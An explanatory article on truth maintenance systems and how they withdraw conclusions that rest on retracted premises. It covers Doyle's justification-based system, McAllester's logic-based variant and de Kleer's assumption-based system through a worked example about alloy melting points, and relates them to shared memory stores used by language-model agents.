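# Truth maintenance systems and the retraction of corrupted beliefs

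## What is a shared concept store, and why do its errors outlive correction?

A truth maintenance system is a component of a reasoning program that records what each conclusion depends on. When someone retracts a premise, the system uses those records to find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. Jon Doyle described such a component in a master's thesis at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1978, and a large literature followed within a dozen years. McAllester (1990) reviewed that literature in *Truth Maintenance* and judged that Doyle's lasting contribution was the general idea of a separate module for managing beliefs, more than any particular mechanism. Engineers used such modules for simulation, search and finding faults in devices.

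The name "truth maintenance system" overstates what these programs do. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, points out that no such program can guarantee the truth of anything it holds, and that "belief" would be a more accurate word. Doyle later came to speak of "reason maintenance". The system only keeps conclusions in line with the grounds for them, but this matters more as more reasoners rely on one another's conclusions.

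### Many readers with short contexts

A shared concept store is a collection of written definitions, facts, rules and summaries, called entries, that many reasoners read and add to. The reasoners may be people or programs. Each works with a short context, so it reads a few entries, adds one or two, and leaves. A person's limit might be ten minutes of attention, while a language model's is its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

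Something like this store appears in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The non-profit Ought developed an idea called factored cognition, which its primer *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. In the version Ought studied in 2018, a worker received one question and could take notes, answer, or pass sub-questions to other workers, who saw nothing else of the problem. Time limits of perhaps 15 minutes kept workers from building up long chains of reasoning that nobody else could see.

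HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes the same idea to its limit. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that same person would with the machine's help, so copies consult copies without end. Christiano offered it as his best precise definition at the time of a person's enlightened judgement.

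Neither scheme needs a store in principle, since each answer can pass up the tree and the work behind it can be discarded. But redoing that work takes time. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them up. Keeping earlier answers and reusing them saves time, and Ought's prototype Affable did this. In one test, its developer, Derek Elkins, worked out the values of two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by question and answer. The stored steps were then enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. Elkins checked that the stored steps were right. If one had been wrong, every later evaluation that used it would also have been wrong, with no human in the loop to notice.

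Ought also ran a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles, each passing notes and code to the next. Players solved 4 of 40 puzzles. They were new to the format and many took only a few turns, so the score is poor evidence about the method, but the relay does show how mistakes can persist. Ought found that players had trouble being confident that no stranger before them had introduced a bug, and sometimes a stranger had. The longest chain had 41 players, and its code still contained a one-line bug when the last player finished. Players spent most of their ten minutes understanding the state of the work, which left little time to question it.

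Language-model agents have since brought such stores into ordinary use. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes production systems that keep observations, preferences and intermediate conclusions in long-lived stores. Several sessions, and increasingly several agents, share these stores, so "one agent's write becomes another agent's premise".

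Many agents also keep a library of skills, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines as reusable procedural artifacts that coordinate tools, memory and current context. A skill may be code, a lesson in plain language or a folder of instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) explains that skills spare agents from working out the same strategy again in every context window. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces the development of these libraries from Voyager, an agent that built up executable skills from experience, to newer projects such as SkillOps and SkillWiki. The newer projects deal with upkeep and with provenance, the record of where an entry came from and what went into it. This work on upkeep suggests that the libraries have grown too large for anyone to read through.

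### Nine entries about two alloys

The vocabulary of the subject is easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a metalworking firm keeps a shared concept store about its alloys, and different readers wrote the nine entries below on different days. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Table S gives alloy K's melting point as 640 °C | premise |
| B | Table T gives alloy K's melting point as 640 °C | premise |
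| M | A margin of 140 °C below the melting point is enough | premise |
| F | Furnace program 3 peaks at 480 °C | premise |
| H | Alloy L melts at 635 °C | premise |
| C | Alloy K melts at 640 °C | A alone, or B alone |
| D | Alloy K's process limit is 500 °C | C and M |
| E | Furnace program 3 is safe for alloy K | D and F |
| G | Alloy K can replace alloy L | A and H |

A premise is an entry that the store accepts without deriving it from other entries, and that someone can later take back. A, B, F, H and M are premises. The store holds no further grounds for a premise, and accepting one does not make it true. The other four entries are derived. D came from subtracting 140 from 640, E from noting that 480 is below 500, and G from comparing 640 with 635 and judging the two alloys close enough to swap.

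A justification is a record that a given set of entries together supports a conclusion. D has one justification, {C, M}, and needs both entries because a melting point without a margin gives no limit. C has two justifications, {A} and {B}, and either is enough. A plain list of sources, such as a footnote on C citing both tables, would not show whether C needs both or only one.

A link is a recorded dependency of one entry on another. The table contains eight links: C to A and B, D to C and M, E to D and F, and G to A and H. The dependents of an entry are all the entries that rest on it, directly or through others. E is a dependent of A, although its author never looked at table S, because E rests on D, D on C, and C on A. The dependents of A are therefore C, D, E and G. The dependents of B are C, D and E, but not G, because G's author went straight to table S and ignored table T.

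### Why deleting the false entry is not enough

Suppose somebody finds that table S is corrupt and deletes A. The other eight entries stay unchanged. A furnace operator who opens the store the next morning reads in E that program 3 is safe for alloy K, and nothing in E shows that this came from table S. Searching the text for "640" helps little. It finds C but misses D, E and G, which rely on the figure without stating it, and it also finds B, which never depended on table S.

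Each reader in this example reasons correctly but checks only one step. D does follow from C and M, so anyone who checks that step will approve it. If every derived entry in a store rests on two others and no two branches share an entry, an entry four steps above its premises has 14 intermediate entries and 16 premises beneath it. A reader who compares it with its two immediate supports has seen 3 of those 31 entries. At ten steps, the reader has seen 3 of 2,047. A longer context lets the reader see more entries, but the number underneath roughly doubles with each step.

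The deleted figure can come back. A later reader who finds D and M can add 140 to 500 and record in a new entry that alloy K melts at 640 °C. This entry looks like independent confirmation, but it derives indirectly from the deleted figure. For this reason, McAllester's specification of a truth maintenance system forbids circular justifications.

The same pattern occurs in agent memories, with more serious consequences. In an example from Li and colleagues, a customer-support agent looks up order 841, gets a wrong result from the lookup tool, and concludes that the order qualifies for a refund. That conclusion goes into a summary of the customer's profile, which still supports the refund after someone corrects the lookup. If the agent has already paid the refund, correcting the store does not reverse the payment.

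In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this the cascade update problem and list its forms: a preference that a user has deleted remains in a summary, the old version of a corrected tool response remains in a cached output, and a stored procedure keeps calling a service under rules the service has dropped. The six existing memory systems they tested kept serving between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries. User profiles have the same problem. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim about a person may stay active after the conversation that supported it is removed.

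An error can outlive its correction even when every reader's copy is up to date. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) considers agents that each hold a local copy of shared facts and requirements. An agent may have the newest version of a requirement and still be about to carry out a plan based on the previous version. Refreshing the copy does not change the plan, because the plan is a separate record. Any correction raises the question, posed in *PLACEMEM* (2026), of which downstream artifacts are no longer safe to reuse. Many agent systems leave this question implicit.

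Deleting a bad entry along with everything derived from it is the right remedy for some purposes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which is about removing messages from a language model's memory at a user's request, counts a deletion as correct only if all the messages the model derived from the deleted one are removed too. A user who wants a confidence forgotten needs every trace gone. Someone correcting an error wants to stop relying on the bad entry and lose as little else as possible. An entry that loses its support may still be true, and an entry can be taken out of use without being erased. *PACMI* (2026) adds that an outdated record remains the correct answer to a question about the past.

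### The reasoner and the bookkeeper

Truth maintenance divides the work between a reasoner and a truth maintenance system, which Shapiro describes as usually being separate programs. The reasoner reads entries, draws a conclusion and records it as a new entry. It then sends the new entry and its justification to the truth maintenance system, which stores them. The truth maintenance system can use these records to find what an entry rests on, find the entries that depend on a premise, and delete an entry together with whatever rests on it. The deletion procedure has to take account of second justifications such as C's.

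The records in a truth maintenance system can cover more than facts. Doyle describes them as showing what a system has computed from what, and he regards beliefs and arguments as only one convenient way to think of them. A definition, a plan or a skill can have a justification in the same sense, so this kind of record might also suit a store of concepts.

A separate bookkeeper has a clear advantage when contexts are short, because no reasoner has to see the whole chain of dependencies. The files record each link, and a simple program can follow the links to any depth. Whoever writes E needs to report only D and F. Whoever wrote D has already reported C and M, and the path from E back to table S is complete even if neither writer knew the whole path.

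This arrangement depends on accurate reports from the reasoner. The bookkeeper has no knowledge of metallurgy, and Shapiro notes that in a system of this kind no logical principle connects an entry to its justifications, so the bookkeeper records whatever the reasoner sends. If the person who entered D had typed in the limit without reporting its justification, D would be stored as a premise, and a search for the dependents of A would stop at C. Li and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own system, where a derivation that nobody recorded never gets repaired. The programs of the 1980s reasoned by applying explicit rules to explicit entries, so they could readily report both. A language model reaches its conclusions by other means, and experiments must determine how accurately it can report what they rest on.

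A firm could keep no records and have its reasoners rederive the whole store from the surviving premises after every correction. That would take an afternoon for nine entries, but with a hundred thousand entries and a model call for every inference, the firm would have to pay to rederive all of them each time one table turned out to be wrong. The new entries might also differ from the old ones even where nothing relevant had changed.

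Table S is corrupt, so its figure for alloy K no longer counts as evidence. The four derived entries, C, D, E and G, are all dependents of A, but table T still gives 640 °C. Which of the four should the store keep serving, and how can a program that contains no information about alloys work this out from the nine recorded entries?

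## How does a system that records reasons withdraw a conclusion?

The store should keep serving C, D and E and stop serving G. C, D and E rest on a melting point that table T still gives, whereas G's only justification includes the corrupt table S. A program can work this out without knowing anything about alloys, because the answer depends only on which entries appear together in which justification.

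Programs of this sort grew out of circuit analysis. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1977) described EL, a set of rules for analysing electronic circuits. EL attached a justification to each fact it deduced, listing the rule and the earlier facts behind it. The program used these records to work out which facts were currently in force and, when an analysis failed, to rule out parts of the search. Doyle, at the same laboratory, turned the bookkeeping into a module that any reasoning program could use. He summarised the design on one page in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977), followed by his thesis and, in 1979, a full journal article. In *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, he dates the two principles behind the system to 1976 and the change of name to "reason maintenance"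 to 1980.

### Nodes, labels and justifications

Doyle's system represents each entry with one node and never reads the entry itself. It labels the node IN if the store currently contains good grounds for the entry and OUT if it contains none.

Each justification has a consequent, which is the entry it supports, and two lists. The in-list names entries that must be IN, and the out-list names entries that must be OUT. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) calls a justification valid when both conditions hold, and an entry needs at least one valid justification to be IN. D's justification has C and M on its in-list and nothing on its out-list. C has two justifications, one with A on its in-list and one with B.

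An entry is a premise in Doyle's sense if it has a justification whose in-list and out-list are both empty. Nothing can invalidate such a justification, so the entry stays IN permanently. That is too rigid for the alloy store, where anyone must be able to withdraw a table. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer 1993), a textbook with working programs, lets the reasoner enable or retract such entries at will, and the alloy store's premises work the same way. The textbook calls these entries assumptions, which is confusing because Doyle uses "assumption" for an entry whose current support has something on its out-list. The textbook also adds a field called the informant to each justification, which holds a note on the inference. The informant has no effect on the labels, but a shared store could use it to record which reader or model drew the conclusion.

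An entry that is OUT is not necessarily false. The claim that alloy K does not melt at 640 °C needs its own entry, with its own justifications, separate from C, the entry that says it does. If only one of the two entries is IN, the store supports that entry's claim. If neither is IN, the store supports neither claim, and if both are IN, it contains conflicting evidence.

Doyle (1983) insists in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* that his system only keeps beliefs in line with the recorded justifications, and does not keep them consistent with one another in any important sense. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on changing beliefs, still describes maintaining consistency as the problem that these systems address. They do react to a contradiction, but only after the reasoner has marked one. If two entries give different melting points for the same alloy, the system cannot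 detect the conflict from their labels.

An IN entry may have several valid justifications. The system picks one as the entry's current support and records the choice. C's current support might be {A}, perhaps because the reader who consulted table S wrote first. Following the current supports down from E gives one complete explanation, in which E rests on D and F, D on C and M, and C on A. The system records only one explanation because the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially. A chain of twenty entries with two justifications each has over a million.

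### The relabelling procedure

Adding a justification with an empty out-list is easy because it can only turn entries from OUT to IN. Retracting a premise takes more care. Forbus and de Kleer's procedure uses a clearing pass (steps 1 and 2) and a restoring pass (steps 3 and 4) over the records.

1. Label the retracted premise OUT.
2. Find every IN entry whose current support includes an entry that is now OUT. Label it OUT too, and repeat until no such entry remains.
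3. Go through all the entries that have just gone OUT. If one of them has a justification whose members are all IN, label the entry IN and make that justification its current support.
4. Whenever an entry comes back IN, check the entries that use it in the same way. Stop when nothing more comes back.

The procedure always ends because the clearing pass only changes labels from IN to OUT, the restoring pass only changes them from OUT to IN, and the store has a finite number of entries.

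Suppose that C's current support is {A} when the firm retracts A. C and G both have A in their current support, so both go OUT. D then goes OUT because it depends on C, and E because it depends on D. In the restoring pass, C still has the justification {B}, and B is IN, so C comes back with {B} as its support. That makes {C, M} valid again, which brings back D, and then {D, F} brings back E. G has no other justification and stays OUT. If C's current support had been {B}, the clearing pass would have touched only G, but the final labels would have been the same. If the firm then retracts B, C, D and E go OUT and stay OUT because they have no valid justification left.

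| Entry | Justifications | At the start | A retracted | A and B retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | {A}; {B} | IN | IN | OUT |
| D | {C, M} | IN | IN | OUT |
| E | {D, F} | IN | IN | OUT |
| G | {A, H} | IN | OUT | OUT |

The system keeps G's justification while G is OUT. If the firm finds that table S was right about alloy K and restores A, the system restores G without anybody comparing the two melting points again. Forbus and de Kleer count this among the main benefits of truth maintenance. Their example is a finite element analysis, a long numerical simulation, whose result the system keeps through every change of premises so that the reasoner never has to run it twice. They also warn that the system accumulates justifications nobody needs, and that truth maintenance slows down a program whose inferences take very little computation. Each inference by a language model requires a model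 call, so the savings should outweigh the overhead for a shared store of model-written entries.

Nobody can remove E while it has a valid justification. Someone who distrusts E must first decide which premise is at fault, then defeat the justification by retracting F or M or both tables.

### Entries that hold each other up

Clearing four entries and then restoring three of them seems wasteful. A shorter procedure would check for another justification as soon as an entry's support fails, and leave the entry IN if there is one. For the nine alloy entries, this gives the right answer with less work, because C's support switches from A to B at once and D and E never change.

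The shortcut fails when justifications run in a circle. For example, a reader might add M's margin back onto D's limit and record {D, M} as a further justification for C. The firm then retracts A, followed by B. Under the shortcut, C loses the justification {B} but stays IN because D and M are both IN. D stays IN because C is IN, and E stays IN too. The melting point and the process limit now rest on each other, so the furnace operator still reads that program 3 is safe, although both tables are gone.

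The shortcut can do damage earlier than this, with no visible sign. When A is withdrawn, the shortcut may switch C's recorded support to {D, M} even though {B} is available. Every label is correct at that moment, because table T does support C. But C's recorded support is now circular, and retracting B later does not affect C, because B is not its recorded support.

Two passes avoid this problem. When B is withdrawn, the clearing pass labels C, D and E OUT before the system looks for any replacement. The restoring pass then checks {D, M} for C, but D is OUT, and {C, M} for D, but C is OUT, so C, D and E all stay OUT.

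Forbus and de Kleer define well-founded support for an entry as a sequence of justifications, the last of which supports that entry. Everything that a justification in the sequence relies on must be either a premise in force or the consequent of an earlier justification in the sequence, and no entry may appear as a consequent twice. E's support at the start is the sequence {A} for C, {C, M} for D, and {D, F} for E. Once A and B are gone, C has no such sequence, because {D, M} would need D earlier in the sequence and D would need C earlier still. In a system without out-lists, an entry is IN exactly when it has well-founded support. If each justification is read as an implication, such as "C and M imply D", the IN entries are the ones that follow logically from the premises.

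A system should not ban circular records altogether. Doyle notes in his 1978 memo that they arise routinely, as with the equations X + Y = 4, X = 1 and Y = 3, any two of which yield the third. The justification {D, M} could also turn out to be useful. If a laboratory measured the limit of 500 °C directly, D would have its own grounds, so it would stay IN after both tables were retracted, and C would come back IN. McAllester bans circularity only in the explanations a system gives, so the constraints in the files may be circular.

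### Support against reachability

A simpler program could follow links without using labels. Starting from A, it would withdraw every dependent, namely C, D, E and G. Three of these still have well-founded support, so it would withdraw too much. The operator would lose a furnace program because of an error in a table that the program's approval did not depend on.

The two methods give the same result when every entry has exactly one justification with an empty out-list. They differ on entries like C, which readers have justified twice. So the extra precision helps only if readers who independently arrive at an existing entry add their justification to it, rather than writing a duplicate or moving on, which would be just as easy.

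Reachability needs only a list of links, but support also depends on which links belong together. A program that has only lists of sources must apply the same rule to C and D. If it requires every source, it withdraws C, D and E when A is withdrawn. If it accepts any one source, D survives on M alone after both tables are withdrawn, and the store still returns a limit calculated from a melting point it no longer has.

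Some recent systems record which pieces of evidence together support a claim. *AutoResearch* (2026) presents cooperating agents that automate research workflows. Each claim has one or more sets of evidence, and each set is sufficient to support it. These sets correspond exactly to the claim's justifications in a justification-based system. Evidence that a claim requires appears in every set.

### The cost of relabelling

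Relabelling takes little compute when all the out-lists are empty. McAllester gives a procedure for a more general kind of constraint that runs in time proportional to the total size of the constraints, so a store twice as large takes at most about twice as long. One way to achieve linear time is to keep a count, for each justification, of its members that are OUT. When an entry comes IN, the program lowers the count of every justification that uses it, and when a count reaches zero, the program labels that justification's consequent IN. It handles each link between an entry and a justification only once. A store of 100,000 derived entries, each with two justifications of two members, has 400,000 links, which an ordinary computer can process in well under a second without any model calls.

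Forbus and de Kleer also consider a system that stores no labels and works out an entry's status whenever someone asks. They judge that storing labels is usually better, because queries tend to far outnumber retractions. Queries should also far outnumber retractions in a shared store that many people read and few correct.

*Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on cleaning up knowledge graphs built by agents, treats the propagation of retractions as a settled problem when the justifications are correct. It adds that minimal deletion is NP-hard even then, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Minimal deletion is the problem of finding the smallest set of items whose removal would eliminate an unwanted conclusion. Retracting a known premise such as A requires no such search.

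### Belief that rests on an absence

Out-lists let an entry depend on the lack of support for another. Suppose the margin in M is a rule of thumb that holds unless someone has measured a different margin for alloy K. The firm can justify M with an empty in-list and an out-list containing another entry, N, "Tests give a different margin for alloy K". As long as N is OUT, M is IN. When a reader adds test results that support N, M goes OUT, and so do D and E. Doyle calls such justifications non-monotonic because a new entry can make existing ones go OUT, whereas in ordinary logic a new axiom never invalidates an existing proof.

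An out-list can also be used to retract a conclusion. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restates Doyle's informal description as exact algorithms and finds no explicit operation in it for removing a justification. As a workaround, the writer can put a dummy entry meaning "removed" on the justification's out-list, then add that entry as a premise later to switch the justification off. In the alloy store, the dummy could be the entry "Table S is corrupt", which would also record the reason for the retraction. But switching the justification back on requires a modified copy with a fresh dummy, so the store grows each time. Beck therefore adds a proper removal operation, which relabels entries only if the deleted justification was the current support of an entry that is IN.

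Letting a conclusion depend on the absence of an entry helps readers with short contexts. A reader who has seen five entries out of a hundred thousand cannot know whether the store contains a warning about alloy K. But that reader can write "safe unless a warning appears" and put the warning on the out-list, and the program will check whether the warning is still absent at every change. This works only if whoever discovers the danger attaches the discovery to that same warning entry. If they describe it in a new entry with different wording, the system cannot connect the two.

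Relabelling is harder with out-lists, because a new justification can turn entries OUT as well as IN. Beck's version records why each OUT entry is OUT by noting one "spoiler" for each of its justifications. A spoiler is an in-list member that is OUT or an out-list member that is IN. When a new justification arrives, the system files it without changing any labels if its consequent is already IN or if the justification has a spoiler. Otherwise, the system collects every entry whose label might change and temporarily labels each one "unknown". It assigns the labels that follow with certainty and guesses the rest. If a guess undermines a label it assigned earlier, the system resets the affected entries and tries again.

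### Loops with two answers or none

The system cannot avoid guessing, because its records may allow more than one valid labelling. A standard example in Doyle's retrospective concerns Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and therefore presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and therefore presumably not. With out-lists, each conclusion rests on the corresponding fact about him and on the absence of the opposite conclusion, so either can be IN with the other OUT. The loop between them runs through two absences, and loops with an even number of absences typically allow two labellings.

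Doyle proved in 1983 that the IN entries of one valid labelling never include all those of another, so the store cannot choose between labellings by taking the fuller one. He wanted the system to move to the labelling closest to its previous state, but did not know whether a program could do this efficiently, and his own program only approximated it. As a result, two copies of a shared store with identical records may give opposite answers about Nixon if they processed the records in different orders.

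A loop with an odd number of absences may have no valid labelling. Suppose one reader of the alloy store records that batch 12 may ship unless it is on hold. Another, who has never seen that rule, records that any batch that may ship goes on hold until someone inspects it. If "may ship" is IN, the hold is IN, so "may ship" must be OUT. If "may ship" is OUT, there is no hold, so "may ship" must be IN. Each rule is sensible, and the problem appears only when the store contains both.

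Doyle called such loops bugs. In his experience they came most often from people who confused OUT with false. Someone who wants to assume F by default should write "F, unless the opposite of F is IN". The mistaken version, "F, unless F is IN", contradicts itself. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm labels a self-defeating entry like this as IN, with itself as its support. Given two rules with the same structure as the shipping and hold rules, the algorithm resets both labels forever. It can also run forever on records that do have a valid labelling if it processes the entries in certain orders, though shuffling the order fixes this.

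*On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) instead marks the entries in an odd loop as undetermined, together with any others that necessarily depend on them. In a store with many authors this would limit the harm, because the rest of the entries would keep their labels and a person would know to check the undetermined ones.

The difficulty goes beyond one algorithm. Doyle showed in 1983 that a program can check a proposed labelling in time that grows no faster than the cube of the combined number of possible components, nodes and justifications. He did not know whether a program could find a labelling in polynomial time. Charles Elkan published an answer in 1990, restated by Beck, that deciding whether a set of justifications with out-lists has any valid labelling is NP-complete. No known method of finding one avoids exponential time in the worst case. The problem stays NP-complete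 even when the system starts from a valid labelling and adds a single justification, so incremental updating is not guaranteed to avoid the difficulty.

These are worst-case results, and the hard cases occur only when a loop runs through an absence. If no loop does, the system can label the store in layers, starting with entries that depend on no absence and then those that depend on absences in lower layers. This takes linear time and produces exactly one valid labelling. The default margin M is harmless, for example, because nothing that supports N depends on M. A store could therefore check each new justification on arrival and reject any that would close a loop through an out-list. It would reject the hold rule for batch 12, which would force the rule's author to look at the shipping rule. It would also reject the second Nixon rule until someone said which of the two takes priority.

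Experience supports caution about out-lists. Forbus and de Kleer call non-monotonic systems "surprisingly hard to use" and leave them out of their textbook. McAllester observed in 1990 that most practical applications did not use them, and *AutoResearch* has no out-lists. A system without out-lists can imitate a default by treating M as an ordinary premise, which a reasoner retracts when N turns up. But a reasoner then has to notice that N bears on M, and one with a short context may easily miss this.

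### What the logic-based variant adds

A justification supports inference in only one direction. C and M together support D, but if D turns out to be wrong, nothing follows about C or M. McAllester's logic-based truth maintenance system removes this restriction. It treats D's justification as the clause "C is false, or M is false, or D is true", and it labels each entry true, false or unknown. Whenever a clause and the existing labels determine another label, the system adds it, a process McAllester calls Boolean constraint propagation. If furnace trials show that D is false while M is true, the system labels C false. A justification-based system could do this only if someone had written separate entries for "not C" and "not D" and justified the first from the second. The logic-based system can also express statements that no justification can, such as "batch 12 came from foundry 1 or from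 foundry 2".

Propagation takes linear time for clauses, but it misses some consequences. McAllester's example has two constraints, "P implies Q" and "not-P implies Q". Q must be true whether P is true or false, but neither constraint alone determines Q, so the system leaves it unknown. He considers this limitation acceptable because no efficient method for finding every consequence is likely to exist.

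Reasoning backwards can also give wrong results in a store of evidence. D follows from C and M by subtraction, so if D is wrong, C or M must be wrong too. The step from A to C is weaker, because table S gives 640 °C and tables are only usually right. If that step were recorded as a strict clause, a false C would make the system conclude that table S does not give 640 °C, although anyone can see the figure there. Adding the missing premise, "Table S is reliable", to C's justification fixes this, because a false C then counts against the table's reliability. Readers who write quickly will often leave such premises out, so one-way justifications are safer for their records.

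Justification-based and logic-based systems both hold one set of labels at a time. If the firm wants to know whether E would still hold if it also lost table T, it has to retract B, read E's label and restore B. McAllester describes a way to reduce the computation needed for such switches by keeping the premises in a stack with the most changeable on top, so that the system can undo a recent change by removing only the labels it added. The firm would still have to switch once for every combination of premises it wanted to test.

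## How can a system track every set of premises at once?

A system can store, with each derived entry, the smallest sets of premises from which the entry follows. For E, these sets are {A, M, F} and {B, M, F}. To check whether E would survive the loss of table T, a program reads both sets. E would survive because {A, M, F} does not include B. Reading the sets changes no records, so the firm has nothing to restore afterwards.

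Johan de Kleer set out this design in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). He worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center on programs that reason about circuits, and he wrote that the idea was "born out of frustration". A program looking for a fault in a circuit has to compare suspicions that contradict one another, but existing systems allowed only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. In Doyle's system, the only direct way to drop an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, which could not be removed. Later systems made premises easy to retract, but Forbus and de Kleer point out that each change still triggers relabelling. If changes are frequent compared with queries, the program spends most of its time relabelling entries that will never be queried.

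### Environments, contexts and labels

An environment of an entry is a set of premises from which the entry can be derived. {A, M, F} is an environment of E. So is the full set {A, B, F, H, M}, although E needs neither H nor both tables. A nogood is a set of premises known to lead to a contradiction. A context consists of a set of premises that contains no nogood, together with every entry that follows from those premises. The alloy store has five premises and no nogoods yet, so it has 2^5 = 32 contexts, one for each set of premises.

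De Kleer's system never lists the contexts. Instead, it gives each entry a label, which here means a list of environments and not the word IN or OUT. The label must meet four conditions:

- Sound: the entry follows from every environment in the label.
- Consistent: no environment in the label contains a nogood.
- Complete: every consistent set of premises from which the entry follows contains at least one environment in the label.
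- Minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

If E's label included {A, M}, it would be unsound, and the store would keep returning the approval to someone who had rejected the furnace program's peak temperature. If it lacked {B, M, F}, it would be incomplete, and E would disappear along with table S. Adding {A, B, M, F} wouldn't change any answers, but it would waste space and slow every later computation.

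When a label meets all four conditions, an entry holds in a context exactly when at least one environment in its label is a subset of the context's premises. A few short environments can therefore stand for many contexts:

| Entry | Label | Contexts in which it holds, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| C | {A}; {B} | 24 |
| D | {A, M}; {B, M} | 12 |
| E | {A, M, F}; {B, M, F} | 6 |
| G | {A, H} | 8 |

In 1987, Reiter and de Kleer defined labels logically, without reference to any algorithm. Each environment corresponds to an implication, such as "if A, M and F, then E", that follows from the justifications but would no longer follow if any of its conditions were removed. They call such an implication a prime implicant, a term from the design of switching circuits. The justifications therefore determine the labels completely, and de Kleer notes that the order in which the justifications arrive makes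 no difference. Two copies of a shared store with the same records will agree on every label, whereas two copies of Doyle's system could disagree about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

### How the system computes a label

The system has work to do when a reasoner adds a justification. Wotawa, in *ATMS*, a set of lecture slides, gives the procedure in detail:

1. Take one environment from the label of each member of the justification and form their union. Do this for every possible choice of environments.
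2. Discard every union that contains a nogood or contains another of the unions.
3. Compare the remaining unions with the label that the consequent already has. Discard any new environment that contains an old one, delete any old environment that contains a new one, and add the rest. If there is nothing to add, stop.
4. If the consequent is a contradiction, record each new environment as a nogood, and delete every environment that contains it from every label in the store.
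5. Otherwise, find each justification that uses the changed entry, and go back to step 1 with it. From the changed entry's label, use only the newly added environments.

Suppose that only the reader of table S has contributed so far. C's label is {A}, D's is {A, M} and E's is {A, M, F}. Another reader now adds the justification {B} to C. Neither {A} nor the new environment {B} contains the other, so C's label becomes {A}; {B}. D's justification uses C, so the system joins {B} with M's label, {M}, and adds {B, M} to D's label. It then joins {B, M} with {F} and adds {B, M, F} to E's label. G's label does not change because its justification uses A directly.

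The system handles loops without special treatment or a clearing pass, because every environment consists of premises and an entry can never gain support from a loop. If a reader records {D, M} as a further justification for C, step 1 produces {A, M} and {B, M}. Each contains an environment that C already has, so step 3 discards both and the procedure stops.

The loop becomes useful if a laboratory measures the process limit directly. That measurement becomes a new premise X, which adds {X} to D's label and, through {D, M}, adds {X, M} to C's label. C would then still have support if both tables were lost. When {X, M} returns to D, the procedure stops again because D's label already has the smaller set {X}.

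### Retraction becomes a lookup

When the firm learns that table S is corrupt, it removes A from the set of premises it accepts. The remaining set, {B, F, H, M}, contains {B}, {B, M} and {B, M, F}, so the store keeps serving C, D and E. It does not contain {A, H}, so the store stops serving G. The labels do not change. If table S turns out to be sound, the firm puts A back and the store serves G again.

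Labels also show how a possible retraction would affect a belief. M and F appear in both of E's environments, so E would no longer hold if either were retracted. A and B appear in one environment each, so E would still hold if the firm lost one table, but not if it lost both.

The firm could also retract A for good by recording {A} as a nogood, which deletes every environment that contains A from every label. De Kleer recommends this method, and it keeps labels short, but it is hard to undo. To remove a nogood, the system must restore any larger nogoods it had discarded as redundant, and it may have to correct every label in the store. If the evidence might later be accepted again, leaving the labels alone and changing the accepted set is safer.

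Sometimes the mistake is in a step of reasoning rather than a premise. For example, another reader may disagree with G's author that the two alloys are close enough to swap. De Kleer adds an extra premise to the justification to stand for the soundness of that step, so that anyone can reject the step without rejecting table S. This would suit a store in which language models draw the conclusions, since any of their inferences might be mistaken, but it enlarges the labels. With an extra premise for each of its five justifications, the alloy store would have ten premises instead of five. Each environment of E would grow from three members to six, because three steps lead from either table to E.

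### Two readers with different premises

The labels don't depend on which premises are currently accepted, so readers who accept different premises can share one store. Suppose the furnace operator rejects table S and works with {B, F, H, M}, while a metallurgist rejects table T and works with {A, F, H, M}. Both can read C, D and E, but only the metallurgist can read G.

Each reader can use the other's conclusions wherever the premises allow. If the metallurgist compares C with H and records that alloy K melts 5 °C higher than alloy L, the new entry gets the label {A, H}; {B, H}. The operator can read it at once because {B, H} lies within the operator's premises, even though the metallurgist was relying on table S.

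The readers may even accept premises that contradict each other. Suppose an engineer adds a premise R, "A margin of 200 °C is needed", and records {M, R} as a nogood. The engineer then derives a process limit of 440 °C from C and R, with the label {A, R}; {B, R}. Readers who accept R will find that program 3, which peaks at 480 °C, is too hot, while readers who accept M will still find E. No entry can rest on both margins, but the system can keep deriving consequences from each. De Kleer criticised earlier systems as overzealous in avoiding contradictions, since premises that can't be combined can still support conclusions separately.

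This rule occasionally deletes a sensible entry. If someone records that the two limits are 60 °C apart and justifies this from both limits, every environment for the entry contains {M, R}, so its label is empty. The writer has to record instead what each margin would imply, which a reader can accept without accepting either margin.

### How labels grow

Alternative justifications add environments to a label, but a justification with several members multiplies together the numbers of environments in its members' labels. Suppose a conclusion needs n steps, and each step can rest on either of two premises used nowhere else. Each way of choosing one premise per step is an environment, and no environment contains another, so the conclusion's label has 2^n environments. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 environments of 20 premises each, although the reasoners recorded only 41 justifications, two for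 each step and one for the conclusion. If the system stores each premise as a four-byte number, this label takes about 84 megabytes.

When every entry has a single justification, every label has at most one environment and the problem does not arise. Labels grow because readers find additional justifications for the same claims. A store should encourage this so that its conclusions can survive the loss of a source.

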